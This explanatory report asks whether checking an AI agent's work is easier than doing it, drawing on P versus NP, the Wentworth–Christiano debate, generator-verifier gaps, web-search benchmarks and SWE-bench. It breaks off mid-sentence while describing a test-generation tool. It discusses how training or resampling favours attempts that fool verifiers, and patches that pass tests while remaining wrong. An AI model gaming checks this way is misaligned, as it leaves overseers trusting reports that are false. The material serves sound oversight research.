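# Is it easier to check that an AI agent completed a task than to do the task?

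## What "easier" means, and why people disagree about it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or the functions of another program. Companies use agents to fix software, search the web, fill in forms and handle customer requests. After each task, a person, a short script or, often, a second language model has to decide whether the agent completed it.

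People who rely on agents tend to assume that checking the work takes less effort than doing it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, list "goal-based agentic tasks" with mathematics and games as areas where correct solutions are hard to produce and relatively easy to check. Plans for supervising AI depend heavily on this assumption. If it is true, a busy person can oversee an agent that does a day's work in ten minutes, and a small model can oversee a large one. Otherwise, the overseer must redo the work or take it on trust. The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one.

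People disagree partly about how agents and checks behave in practice, but a surprising amount of the disagreement comes from writers using "easier" to mean different things.

### A refund and its verifier

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel their Friday flight and refund the card they paid with. The airline's agent has tools to find a booking, cancel it, issue a refund and send an email. It uses each in turn and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

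The *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent observed, wrote and did at each step of the attempt. The *environment state* is the actual condition of the airline's database and payment system, whether or not the trajectory shows it. The two can differ, since an agent can announce a refund that the payment system then rejects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with an agent that books flights. The agent's closing message may report a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

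A *verifier* is anything that returns pass or fail on an attempt. For the refund, it could be a script that queries the database, an employee who reads the trajectory, or a *judge*, which is a language model used as a verifier. Anthropic sketches a test for a support agent that combines several verifiers. One script checks that the ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed". Another looks in the trajectory for an identity check and for a refund within a set limit. A judge reads the conversation and assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained things clearly.

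Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is a wrong attempt that the verifier passes. For example, an agent might refund a fare as a travel voucher, and the verifier might check only for the word "refunded". A *false rejection* is a correct attempt that the verifier fails. For example, an agent might rightly withhold a cancellation fee of 20 euros, and the verifier might check for a refund of the full fare. Anthropic reports a case that resembles a false rejection. On an airline task from the benchmark τ²-bench, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that allowed a better solution for the customer, and the evaluation counted the attempt as a failure. Whether that verdict was mistaken depends on whether "correct" means what the customer wanted or what the airline intended, and a script cannot determine which meaning is right.

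Suppose the agent handles 100 such requests, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The verifier passes 54 of the correct attempts and 10 of the wrong ones. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct attempts that the verifier fails, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong attempts that it passes, here 10 of 40, or 25%. *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that are correct, here 54 of 64, or about 84%.

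Precision is usually the number a supervisor needs, because the supervisor sees a pass and wants to know what it is worth. It depends on the agent as much as on the verifier. Write p for the share of attempts that are correct, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate. Then

precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

If the same verifier checks a weaker agent that gets only 20 of 100 requests right, it passes 18 correct attempts and 20 wrong ones. Precision drops to 47%, although the verifier is as good as before.

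The error rates also depend on which attempts were checked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than the same sentence with "London". Similarly, an agent's failure is easier to catch if it never used the refund tool than if it sent the right amount to an old card of the same customer. A supervisor therefore can't learn much about subtle failures from a false acceptance rate measured on obvious ones.

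### Cost, accuracy and skill

"Checking is easier than doing" can mean that a check takes less time or money than the work. It can also mean that, with equal effort, a checker's verdicts are right more often than a doer's results, or that someone without the skill or knowledge to do the work can still judge it. All three are true in the usual examples, which may be why writers switch between them without noticing.

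Whether checking the refund is easier than making it depends on who checks and whether "easier" refers to time, skill, access or accuracy. The customer can check it with no skill and near-perfect accuracy by looking at a bank statement, but has to wait some days for the money to arrive. An engineer at the airline can check it in seconds, but needs access to the payment system and some knowledge of how it stores refunds. An employee who reads the trajectory doesn't have to wait or have that access, but will be wrong whenever the agent's account of events is wrong.

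Reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one, but its advantage is smaller when "easier" refers to accuracy or skill. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, compared the effort of writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with the effort of reviewing one. Writing takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Two committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because committees can agree and both be wrong, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewing also requires nearly as much skill as writing, because the reviewers are themselves researchers in the field.

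Comparing accuracy at doing and checking requires particular care because the two have different baselines. A model that guesses at random will almost never name the right capital, but it will be right half the time if it only has to say whether an answer is correct. If nine in ten attempts are correct, a verifier that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract from a verifier's accuracy the score it would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

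A model's ability to check answers also varies from task to task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task on gene sequences in which models almost never produced a valid answer, though several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. But on networks of electrical resistors, the models made systematic errors in checking the solution because they failed to reconstruct it.

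### The case for easier checking

Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to do. People solve a grid by trying many candidates against the constraints, but they can check a completed grid by reading each row, column and box once for repeated digits.

Computer scientists make this contrast precise with two classes of problems, P and NP. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes P as the problems a computer can solve easily, and NP as those that are easy to check once someone has solved them, like jigsaws and sudoku. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, but most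 computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but not to solve. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

The gap between solving and checking is less settled than these examples suggest. For about 25 years many researchers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps to solve in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in fewer than exponentially many steps, though still too many to put the problem in P. A computer checked the proof, and the checked version is enough to refute the hypothesis,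 as the Czech news site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The algorithm brings the best known worst-case time for solving 3-SAT closer to the time needed to check a solution, which has not changed.

Leike's case relies mostly on everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike also names exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is that signature. The market in nutritional supplements is full of poor products because buyers lack the laboratory equipment needed to tell good ones from bad.

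In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei places tasks on a scale by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudoku is at one end, because a solution is much easier to check than to find. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, since the natural way to check the sum is to do the addition again. At the other end are an essay whose claims take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of "only bison and broccoli", which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test.

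Wei adds that people can move a task along this scale by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem, and with good test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. This saves effort, but somebody has to produce the key or the tests, and that work is not itself checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a specification means judging an object that already exists, while writing one means producing something from scratch. Whether the advance work is worthwhile depends on how often people use it. A carefully written script makes sense for a developer who trains an agent on one refund task thousands of times, but not for a customer with one refund to check.

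The "verifier's law" of Wei's title holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
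5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

In a test copy of the airline's systems, the refund can be checked quickly and at scale. There is also an objective right answer, unless someone finds a loophole in the policy. How noisy the check is depends entirely on how the developer wrote the script. A refund is either right or wrong, so it doesn't provide a continuous reward, though Wei notes that averaging pass and fail over many examples gives a graded score.

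None of the five conditions compares how hard a task is to check with how hard it is to do. Adding two three-digit numbers, for example, meets all but the last condition, yet takes as long to check as to do. The law is a prediction about training, and it could be true even if checking were never easier than doing. Wei also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except continuous reward, and that benchmarks failing the other four would be unlikely to become popular. The evidence for the law, AI's long record of solving checkable tasks, therefore comes from tasks that people chose partly because they could check them.

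### The halting-program argument

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who have studied P and NP overgeneralize when they come away with the intuition that checking is easier than producing. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can conclude only that where checking is easy, it is easier than producing. Wentworth calls this "rather a less impressive claim".

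The post then gives a case where checking is harder than doing. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since it can just print a word and end. Checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine this for every program. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

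In this example, the producer needs only one object with the property and can pick an easy one, while the checker must decide whether any given object has the property. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), which is about grammars and formal languages, explains the difference between generating a sentence and analysing one in the same way. It says that whoever analyses "has no choice", because the input fixes the difficulty. It adds that producing can become as hard as analysing, or harder, once the producer has to meet tight constraints.

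An agent is somewhere in between. It cannot pick an easy object, because the customer has named the booking and the card, so in that respect the halting example makes the producer's job look too easy. But the agent does choose its own route, and the verifier must be ready for any route it took. Suppose it cancelled the right flight and refunded the right card, but also cancelled the customer's return flight. One lookup confirms the refund, much as one piece of evidence is enough for a problem in NP. Confirming that nothing else went wrong is different, because the verifier must consider everything the agent could have touched. One commenter on Wentworth's post draws this distinction for plans, noting that seeing a plan does not make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message, even when it contains none.

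### The replies, and which of them carry over to agents

Paul Christiano, one of the originators of training models on human feedback, replied to Wentworth in the comments that a customer can reject work that is hard to check and ask for a replacement. His first example is a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. The same applies to programs. If someone hands over a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, the customer can ask for another program without working out whether this one halts.

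Under this reply, the verifier rejects borderline cases, accepting some false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances. That is often a good trade. It works for agents whose work has no effect until someone accepts it, such as an agent that proposes a code change, because a reviewer who cannot follow the change can ask for a simpler one. It works badly for the refund. By the time the verifier is in doubt, the agent has cancelled the booking and may have moved the money, and a second attempt has to deal with those changes. The airline could make the agent submit a plan for approval before it acts, but then the verifier is judging only a plan, and the payment system can still reject the refund afterwards.

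Asking again also creates a problem that the sand pile example doesn't show. Suppose every attempt is wrong because the task is beyond the agent, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate of only 5%. If the verifier's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that it passes at least one of twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A supervisor who keeps sending work back until something passes will therefore end up with wrong work on the tasks the agent cannot do.

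Wentworth answered Christiano that borderline cases are a symptom of how hard it is to check when the verifier has to work for any input. This matters when an adversary is looking for inputs that fool the verifier. Asking for another case in place of a borderline one then does not help much, because the adversary will look for cases that seem clear but are not. On this view, people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano replied that nobody could write papers to that standard either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

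The point about adversaries applies to agents more fully than the others do, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. If developers train an agent to pass a check, or run it many times and keep whatever passes, the process favours attempts that pass, including wrong ones. Leike, who is on the optimistic side, concedes the point about inputs designed to mislead. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to simple tricks. Leike also doubts that checking stays easier when code might be too dangerous to run, and suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could take less work than finding a hidden flaw.

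Christiano also argued that although it may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, it is quite easy to confirm a correct claim that one is there. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's work, and people could check the flaws it reports. In the refund example, if a second agent reports that "the money went to a voucher", a person can check this with a single lookup instead of an open-ended search. Another commenter objected that confirming flaws, however many, never gives people a reason to believe that none are left. Wentworth added that if people could not recognise some flaws even when someone pointed them out, they would mostly fail to notice such cases, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. Christiano's answer was to look at fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software, where someone who claims to have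 found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

Several commenters made a different complaint, that the halting example is unfair because the producer offers no support for the claim. The producer could instead supply a proof, and the checker could refuse any proof that is too hard to follow. Cook's primes example shows how much difference this can make. A producer can make a number that is the product of exactly two primes by picking two and multiplying them, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that an unexplained 2,000-digit number has this property. If the producer also sends the two primes, the check is quick. In the refund example, the proof could be a transaction number that the verifier can look up in the payment system, and the airline can request one at no cost.

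However, a proof establishes only the exact statement it proves. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to Root.cz, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the algorithm's running time than the published paper does, though the bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Recognizing that the difference was harmless required knowledge of the subject. Wentworth discusses the same problem in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) and its comments. An AI might give a buyer a formal proof that a certain fridge is the best one for them, given their long-term values. The buyer could not check the proof, because it must start from assumptions about those values, and the buyer does not understand the values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right.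 A client who buys code from a contractor is not much better off, because formally stating what the code should do can be as much work as writing it.

That later post also describes a disagreement about whether checking is easy. Wentworth expects that most household objects, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would turn out on close study to be bad in ways that buyers don't notice and makers therefore have no reason to fix. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks such objects are rare. Even if Wentworth is right about the refrigerator, that shows only that checking a refrigerator is hard, not that it is harder than building one. People who defend "checking is easier than doing" usually mean only the comparison. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know both how hard checking is and how it compares with doing the task. If checking takes a tenth of the effort of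 doing, delegation saves effort, but it may not be safe if the check still misses a third of the faults.

### The generator-verifier gap

Researchers often measure this with a quantity that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined in *Mind the Gap* for language models that check answers and select among them. They call it the generation-verification gap; this report uses the name *generator-verifier gap*. It is how much better the results are when a verifier selects or weights a generator's attempts than when an attempt is taken unchecked.

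Let f be the generator and J(f) the average quality of its answers over some set of tasks. If an answer counts 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, J(f) is just the share of correct answers. Let g be the verifier, which gives a score û_g(x, y) to answer y on task x, and let w be a rule that turns scores into weights. Reweighting produces a new distribution over answers,

f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)),

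in which answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores less so. The gap is the improvement in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

When a verifier returns only pass or fail, the simplest rule gives weight 1 to a pass and 0 to a fail, which discards the failed attempts. The share of the remaining attempts that are correct is the precision. So on a single task, the gap is precision minus p, the share of all attempts that are correct. If the 100 refund attempts were all at the same request, the gap would be 84.4% − 60%, or 24.4 percentage points.

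Some algebra shows what drives this number. Substituting the formula for precision gives

gap = p(1 − p)(1 − r − a) / q,

where q is the share of all attempts that the verifier passes. The factor 1 − r − a measures how well the verifier tells correct attempts from wrong ones, and it is zero when the verifier passes both equally often. But the factor p(1 − p) has nothing to do with the verifier. It goes to zero when the generator is nearly always wrong and also when it is nearly always right.

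Song and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that is already 99% accurate, which even a perfect verifier can improve by at most one percentage point. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each task by the largest improvement possible on that task. In the table, the refund verifier still has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 25%, and only the agent changes.

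| Attempts that are correct | Precision | Gap (percentage points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47.4% | 27.4 | 34% |
| 60% | 84.4% | 24.4 | 61% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 | 70% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 72% |

In the bottom row the gap shrinks to 0.7, although the verifier still catches three in four wrong attempts, as it does in every other row. The gap is small because the generator makes so few errors for the verifier to catch. Song and colleagues add that the few errors a 99% accurate generator still makes are likely to be subtle, so in practice the false acceptance rate would probably rise as well. A small gap could therefore come from a shortage of errors or from poor checking, and only the error rates can show which. A small gap is better evidence that checking is hard when the generator makes many errors. Song and colleagues measured gaps of under one point on trivia questions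 that the best model in one family answered correctly 41% of the time.

The gap can also be zero because of how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose an agent gets 99 kinds of request right every time and the hundredth wrong every time. No request has both good and bad attempts to choose from, so selection improves nothing. A verifier that rejected every attempt at the hundredth kind would still be very useful to the airline, which could pass those customers to a human.

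"Easier" can refer to accuracy, cost or skill. The gap comes closest to measuring accuracy and leaves out the other two. For example, an airline could verify each refund by having an expert redo the whole request and compare the results. The gap might well be large, but the check would cost at least as much as the work.

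## Search questions: hard to answer, quick to check if the answer is known

Of all the work agents do, web search is where checking is most likely to be easier than doing. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 search questions that OpenAI published in 2025, is one of Wei's examples of the verifier's law. Answering a question can require browsing hundreds of websites, but someone who already has a candidate answer can search directly to see whether it fits.

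The people who write such questions create this difference on purpose by working backwards. They start from a fact, collect other things that are true of it, and ask for the fact using only those clues. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a program that does this automatically to train search agents. The program builds a tree by attaching clues to a target and further clues to those clues. It then replaces specific details with descriptions that fit several things, while making sure that the clues together still identify the target. The program can validate a question directly because it has the target and the tree, whereas a solver has only the clues and must keep track of several candidates and test them against clues from other branches.

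People find BrowseComp very hard. Applicants for the job of writing a newer set of questions, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), each had to try ten BrowseComp questions using only web search, and to spend at least two hours before giving up. The pass mark was two out of ten.

The best agents now answer about nine in ten questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent and 93.3% for several agents working together. Steel.dev's leaderboard shows 84.0% for AREX-2, which has only 27 billion parameters. Agents this accurate make few errors for a verifier to catch, so the more informative measurements of checking come from weaker agents.

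### With a stored answer and without one

All of these scores depend on a stored reference answer. A judge decides whether the agent's final answer matches it, which takes one call to a model and requires no searching and no knowledge of the subject. But someone who asks an agent a real question has no reference answer, so they have to check the agent's answer against the question itself.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes a BrowseComp question that asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series featured in a globally recognized record book and in an Australian photographer's publication, the third inspired a "legacy sequel", and the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub.

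Suppose an agent names a game. Its encyclopedia entry should give the year and the series, and a list of the series should show which games came first, third and fifth. One search can connect the first game to the record book, and another can connect the third to a later sequel. These checks take only a few page visits. The photographer clue takes longer to check because the question doesn't include the name of the person or the publication. If a search finds nothing, the checker can't tell whether the clue is false or the page is obscure. For the last clue, one page can confirm that the fifth game has a Chinese dub, but the checker also has to confirm that none of the previous four had one, because the clue says it was the first.

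Zeng and colleagues measured how much searching such checks take. They changed only a search agent's instructions, so that it looked for evidence about a proposed answer and gave a confidence score. The table shows the average number of search-tool calls for three models on BrowseComp and GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need less searching.

| Model | BrowseComp: solving | BrowseComp: checking | GAIA: solving | GAIA: checking |
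|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Checking takes about a quarter of the effort of solving in the best case and barely less effort than solving in the worst. On a fourth benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, the two took such similar effort that the researchers did not use a verifier. The difference seems to depend on how much searching a question requires, so it is largest on questions designed to have hard-to-find answers.

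Tool calls measure effort, and a verdict that takes few calls can still be wrong. Better evidence on accuracy comes from a test in which verifiers chose among several attempts at 100 BrowseComp questions. With eight attempts per question, GLM-4.5's most common answer was right 35.7% of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and increased accuracy to 40.8%. Keeping the original eight and weighting each answer by the verifier's confidence took about 100 more calls and increased accuracy to 45%. With only 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be luck, but the difference in tool calls is too large for that.

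The verifiers still missed many correct answers. At least one of K2's 16 attempts was right on about 34% of the questions, but picking the attempt that the verifier scored highest gave only 23%. Skill at searching was also a poor predictor of skill at checking. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, answered 43% of the questions on its own but did not work well as a verifier. The researchers instead used GLM-4.5 to check its answers, although GLM-4.5 answered only 19% on its own. With 16 attempts per question, the combination reached 69%. Some of that gain must come from voting, which often helps even without a verifier, but the weaker searcher evidently helped the stronger one.

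### Ruling out a second answer

These verifiers check whether a candidate meets the conditions in the question, which establishes that it is correct only if nothing else meets them. If two games from 1992 fit every clue, a judge with a stored answer will fail an agent that names the other game, while a verifier without a stored answer will pass that agent. To find out whether a second game exists, a checker would have to go through every series with at least five games and one from 1992, which is the search the agent was supposed to do. The checker can avoid that search only by trusting the question's author that there is one answer.

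*LiveBrowseComp* uses several language models to check whether a question has more than one correct answer. The models produce a broad pool of rival answers, and people then check whether any rival meets every condition. If one does, the team drops the question. This takes much less work than an exhaustive search, but it misses any correct rival that none of the models produced.

Even confirming a known answer can be slow. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for documents supporting every clue in BrowseComp's questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find the evidence. Fourteen students then checked the evidence for 1,005 questions clue by clue. Where it fell short, they searched for at least 20 more minutes before giving up on the question. This took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, including some time spent marking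 the relevant passages. Only 830 questions passed. The rest failed most often because neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence, even with the answer.

Agents also often solve a question by checking a guess, which makes solving and checking harder to compare. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools. When agents could search, more than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. An agent that starts with the right guess skips most of the search that makes these questions hard.

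To see how much agents relied on confirmation, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer from the agents' search collection. Across six models, the average share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search tools. Agents apparently abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right because they couldn't find support for them. A verifier that reacted the same way would reject correct answers whenever the supporting page was hard to find.

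The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the team built the set, so guessing is nearly useless. Every agent scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, even though people needed about as much effort on both sets. High scores on BrowseComp therefore partly reflect what models remember and overstate how well agents find things they don't already know.

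### Answers with many parts

BrowseComp uses short answers because they are easy to match, but many requests don't have a short answer. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) points out that open-ended research has no single acceptable answer, so an evaluator who only accepts work that matches one reference will reject good work.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) presents a method meant to keep checking reliable without a stored answer. Its 130 tasks require long searches on live websites, and the right answers can change from day to day. One task is to find five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The answer changes with prices and stock, but the requirements for a good answer are known in advance. The paper turns them into a tree of small checks, called a rubric. The average rubric has 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

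Each leaf of the tree is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cited page shows the stated price. One tool, the Extractor, pulls names, prices and links out of the answer. A second, the Verifier, compares each statement with the requirement or with the cited page. Both use OpenAI's o4-mini model. The tree then combines the results from the bottom up. Some children of a node are critical, meaning that the node fails if they do. For a node v, the score s(v) is

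- 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- the average score of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1;
- 1, if every critical child scores 1 and there are no other children.

If the budget is critical and the five pieces of furniture are not, an answer within budget with four suitable pieces scores 0.8, while an answer over budget scores 0 even if all five pieces are suitable. A rubric can also make one check depend on an earlier one. If a task asks for a paper and then its first author's email address, an answer with the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

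To test the judges, the researchers took two answers to each of 15 tasks and had a person repeat all 720 leaf checks. The person and the judges disagreed on 35. A developer reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the person was wrong in 27. In three, the Verifier was too strict or too lenient. In four, the information was inside a collapsed section of a web page, where the judge could not see it. In the last, two cited sources gave different years. Counting the three Verifier mistakes and the four cases of hidden information as errors gives an accuracy of 99.03%.

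That figure is for single checks, and each answer needed 24 of them on average. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 24 right would be about 79%. The chance of a correct overall verdict is probably higher, since errors may cluster in a few answers and some would not change the verdict. But the review covered only disagreements, so it missed any cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. The judge also accepts a statement if at least one cited source supports it, so a false statement can pass if the source is wrong.

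These judges take far more work to build than to run. Creating the tasks and their judges took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. People who attempted a sample of the tasks spent an average of 18 minutes on each, though they fully succeeded only 54% of the time. Writing the check therefore took far longer than doing the task once, and is worth the effort only if many agents attempt the same task.

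### Finding what is missing

The furniture task requires five items, so a judge can see at once if one is missing. Checking is much harder when a task requires every item of some kind. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 200 such tasks. One is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells, and an agent succeeds only if it gets every cell right.

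Once the reference exists, checking is nearly mechanical. A program matches the rows by date and compares the cells, and a model judges whether two spellings refer to the same venue. The results matched human evaluators' judgments about 98% of the time with each of the four models used as the judge.

The hard part is producing the reference. Several annotators had to search, revise and cross-check one another's work. When ten other people each did two tasks alone, with any tools and no time limit, they produced a perfect table only 20% of the time. The length of the tables explains much of this. Someone who gets each cell right with 99.9% probability has only about a 7% chance of filling 2,665 cells without an error. A supervisor who checks an agent's table by redoing the task would usually produce a second imperfect table.

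Without a reference, a supervisor can still check a random sample of, say, 50 concerts from the agent's list to get a fair idea of how many entries are wrong. The supervisor can't sample the concerts that the agent left out, but a second, independent search gives an estimate of how complete the list is. If that search finds 100 concerts and 95 of them are on the agent's list, the list is perhaps 95% complete. This estimate is likely to be too high, because the two searches will tend to miss the same poorly documented shows. Omissions were also more common than wrong entries in every group of tasks that Wong and colleagues tested.

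A short answer can hide the same problem. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of 302 long search tasks, describes a chain of steps that begins with listing all films that earned over $1 billion. The agent then finds the one with the highest rate of return, that film's most important award, and the city of the award, which is the final answer. A checker can quickly confirm the award and the city, but confirming that the film had the highest return requires comparing it with every film that earned over $1 billion, including any the agent overlooked. *VeriWeb* therefore stores an answer for each stage as well as for the whole task, so evaluators can test the list separately, or give the agent a correct list and test only the later stages. Again, someone must have made the correct list beforehand.

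Another option is to replace "list everything" with "find the k items that meet this condition", as *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) does. The question writer knows k and the items in advance. No search engine can filter by the condition, so the agent still has to inspect the items one at a time. If it has time to inspect T of N items, its chance of finding all k is roughly (T/N)ᵏ. With three targets, an agent that inspects half the items would find them all about one time in eight. This suits a benchmark because the task stays hard while the answer can be checked exactly. It doesn't help a user who wants a complete list and doesn't know how many items should be on it.

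## Bug fixes that pass the tests but are wrong or unacceptable

A checker can compare the answer to a search question with a stored one, but programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, and two correct fixes may have no line in common. Evaluators therefore run the patched program and test what it does. This usually takes minutes and needs no expert. But a test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of, and it may depend on details that only its writer knew.

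### How SWE-bench decides that a bug is fixed

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task is a bug that people have already fixed. On the code-hosting site GitHub, someone describes a bug in an "issue", and a developer submits a "pull request", which contains a code change and tests for it. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it if they are satisfied.

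The benchmark repeats this process with an agent in the developer's place:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository, which is the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The agent edits the code. Its edits make up a patch.
3. A script runs the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix. They show whether the bug is gone.
4. The script also runs the pass-to-pass tests, which pass both with and without the developer's fix. They show whether the patch broke something that used to work.

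The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. These are *hidden tests*, which the agent does not see while it works. A *plausible patch* is a code change that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

A short invented example shows how a plausible patch can be wrong. Suppose an airline has a function that adds up the fares it owes to a group of passengers:

```python
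def total_refund(fares):
    return sum(fares)
```

An issue reports that the function crashes when a fare is missing from the database, and asks for it to skip missing fares. The hidden tests are:

```python
assert total_refund([None]) == 0        # must change from fail to pass
assert total_refund([100, 50]) == 150   # must keep passing
```

The agent submits this patch:

```python
def total_refund(fares):
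    if None in fares:
        return 0
    return sum(fares)
```

Both tests pass, but if one passenger's fare is 100 and the other's is missing, the group now gets nothing instead of 100. The old code at least crashed, which somebody would have noticed. A test with one known fare and one missing fare would catch the mistake, but the person writing the tests has to think of that case.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar case from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. In the official test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately, which passes that test. But when only an x value is missing, the two lists have different lengths and the function stops with an error.

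Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a bug in the web framework Django, where a command's request to "flush" its output (send it on immediately) had no effect. The official test writes text, requests a flush, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush reached the underlying output. A Qwen model's patch added a flush to every write, so the test passed even though the explicit request still had no effect. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no flush function, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral, fixed the explicit request and got identical test results.

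### How many passing patches are wrong

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected all 877 plausible patches that the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands produced for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that developers had screened for quality.

The benchmark's script runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request, so it can miss a patch that breaks code tested by other files. Wang and colleagues first addressed this oversight by running every test file in each project, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developer's own fix passed. This check used existing tests and needed only more computing time.

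To find mistakes that no existing test catches, they built a tool called PatchDiff. It takes the agent's patch and the developer's fix and looks for a test that one passes and the other fails. The tool works in several steps:

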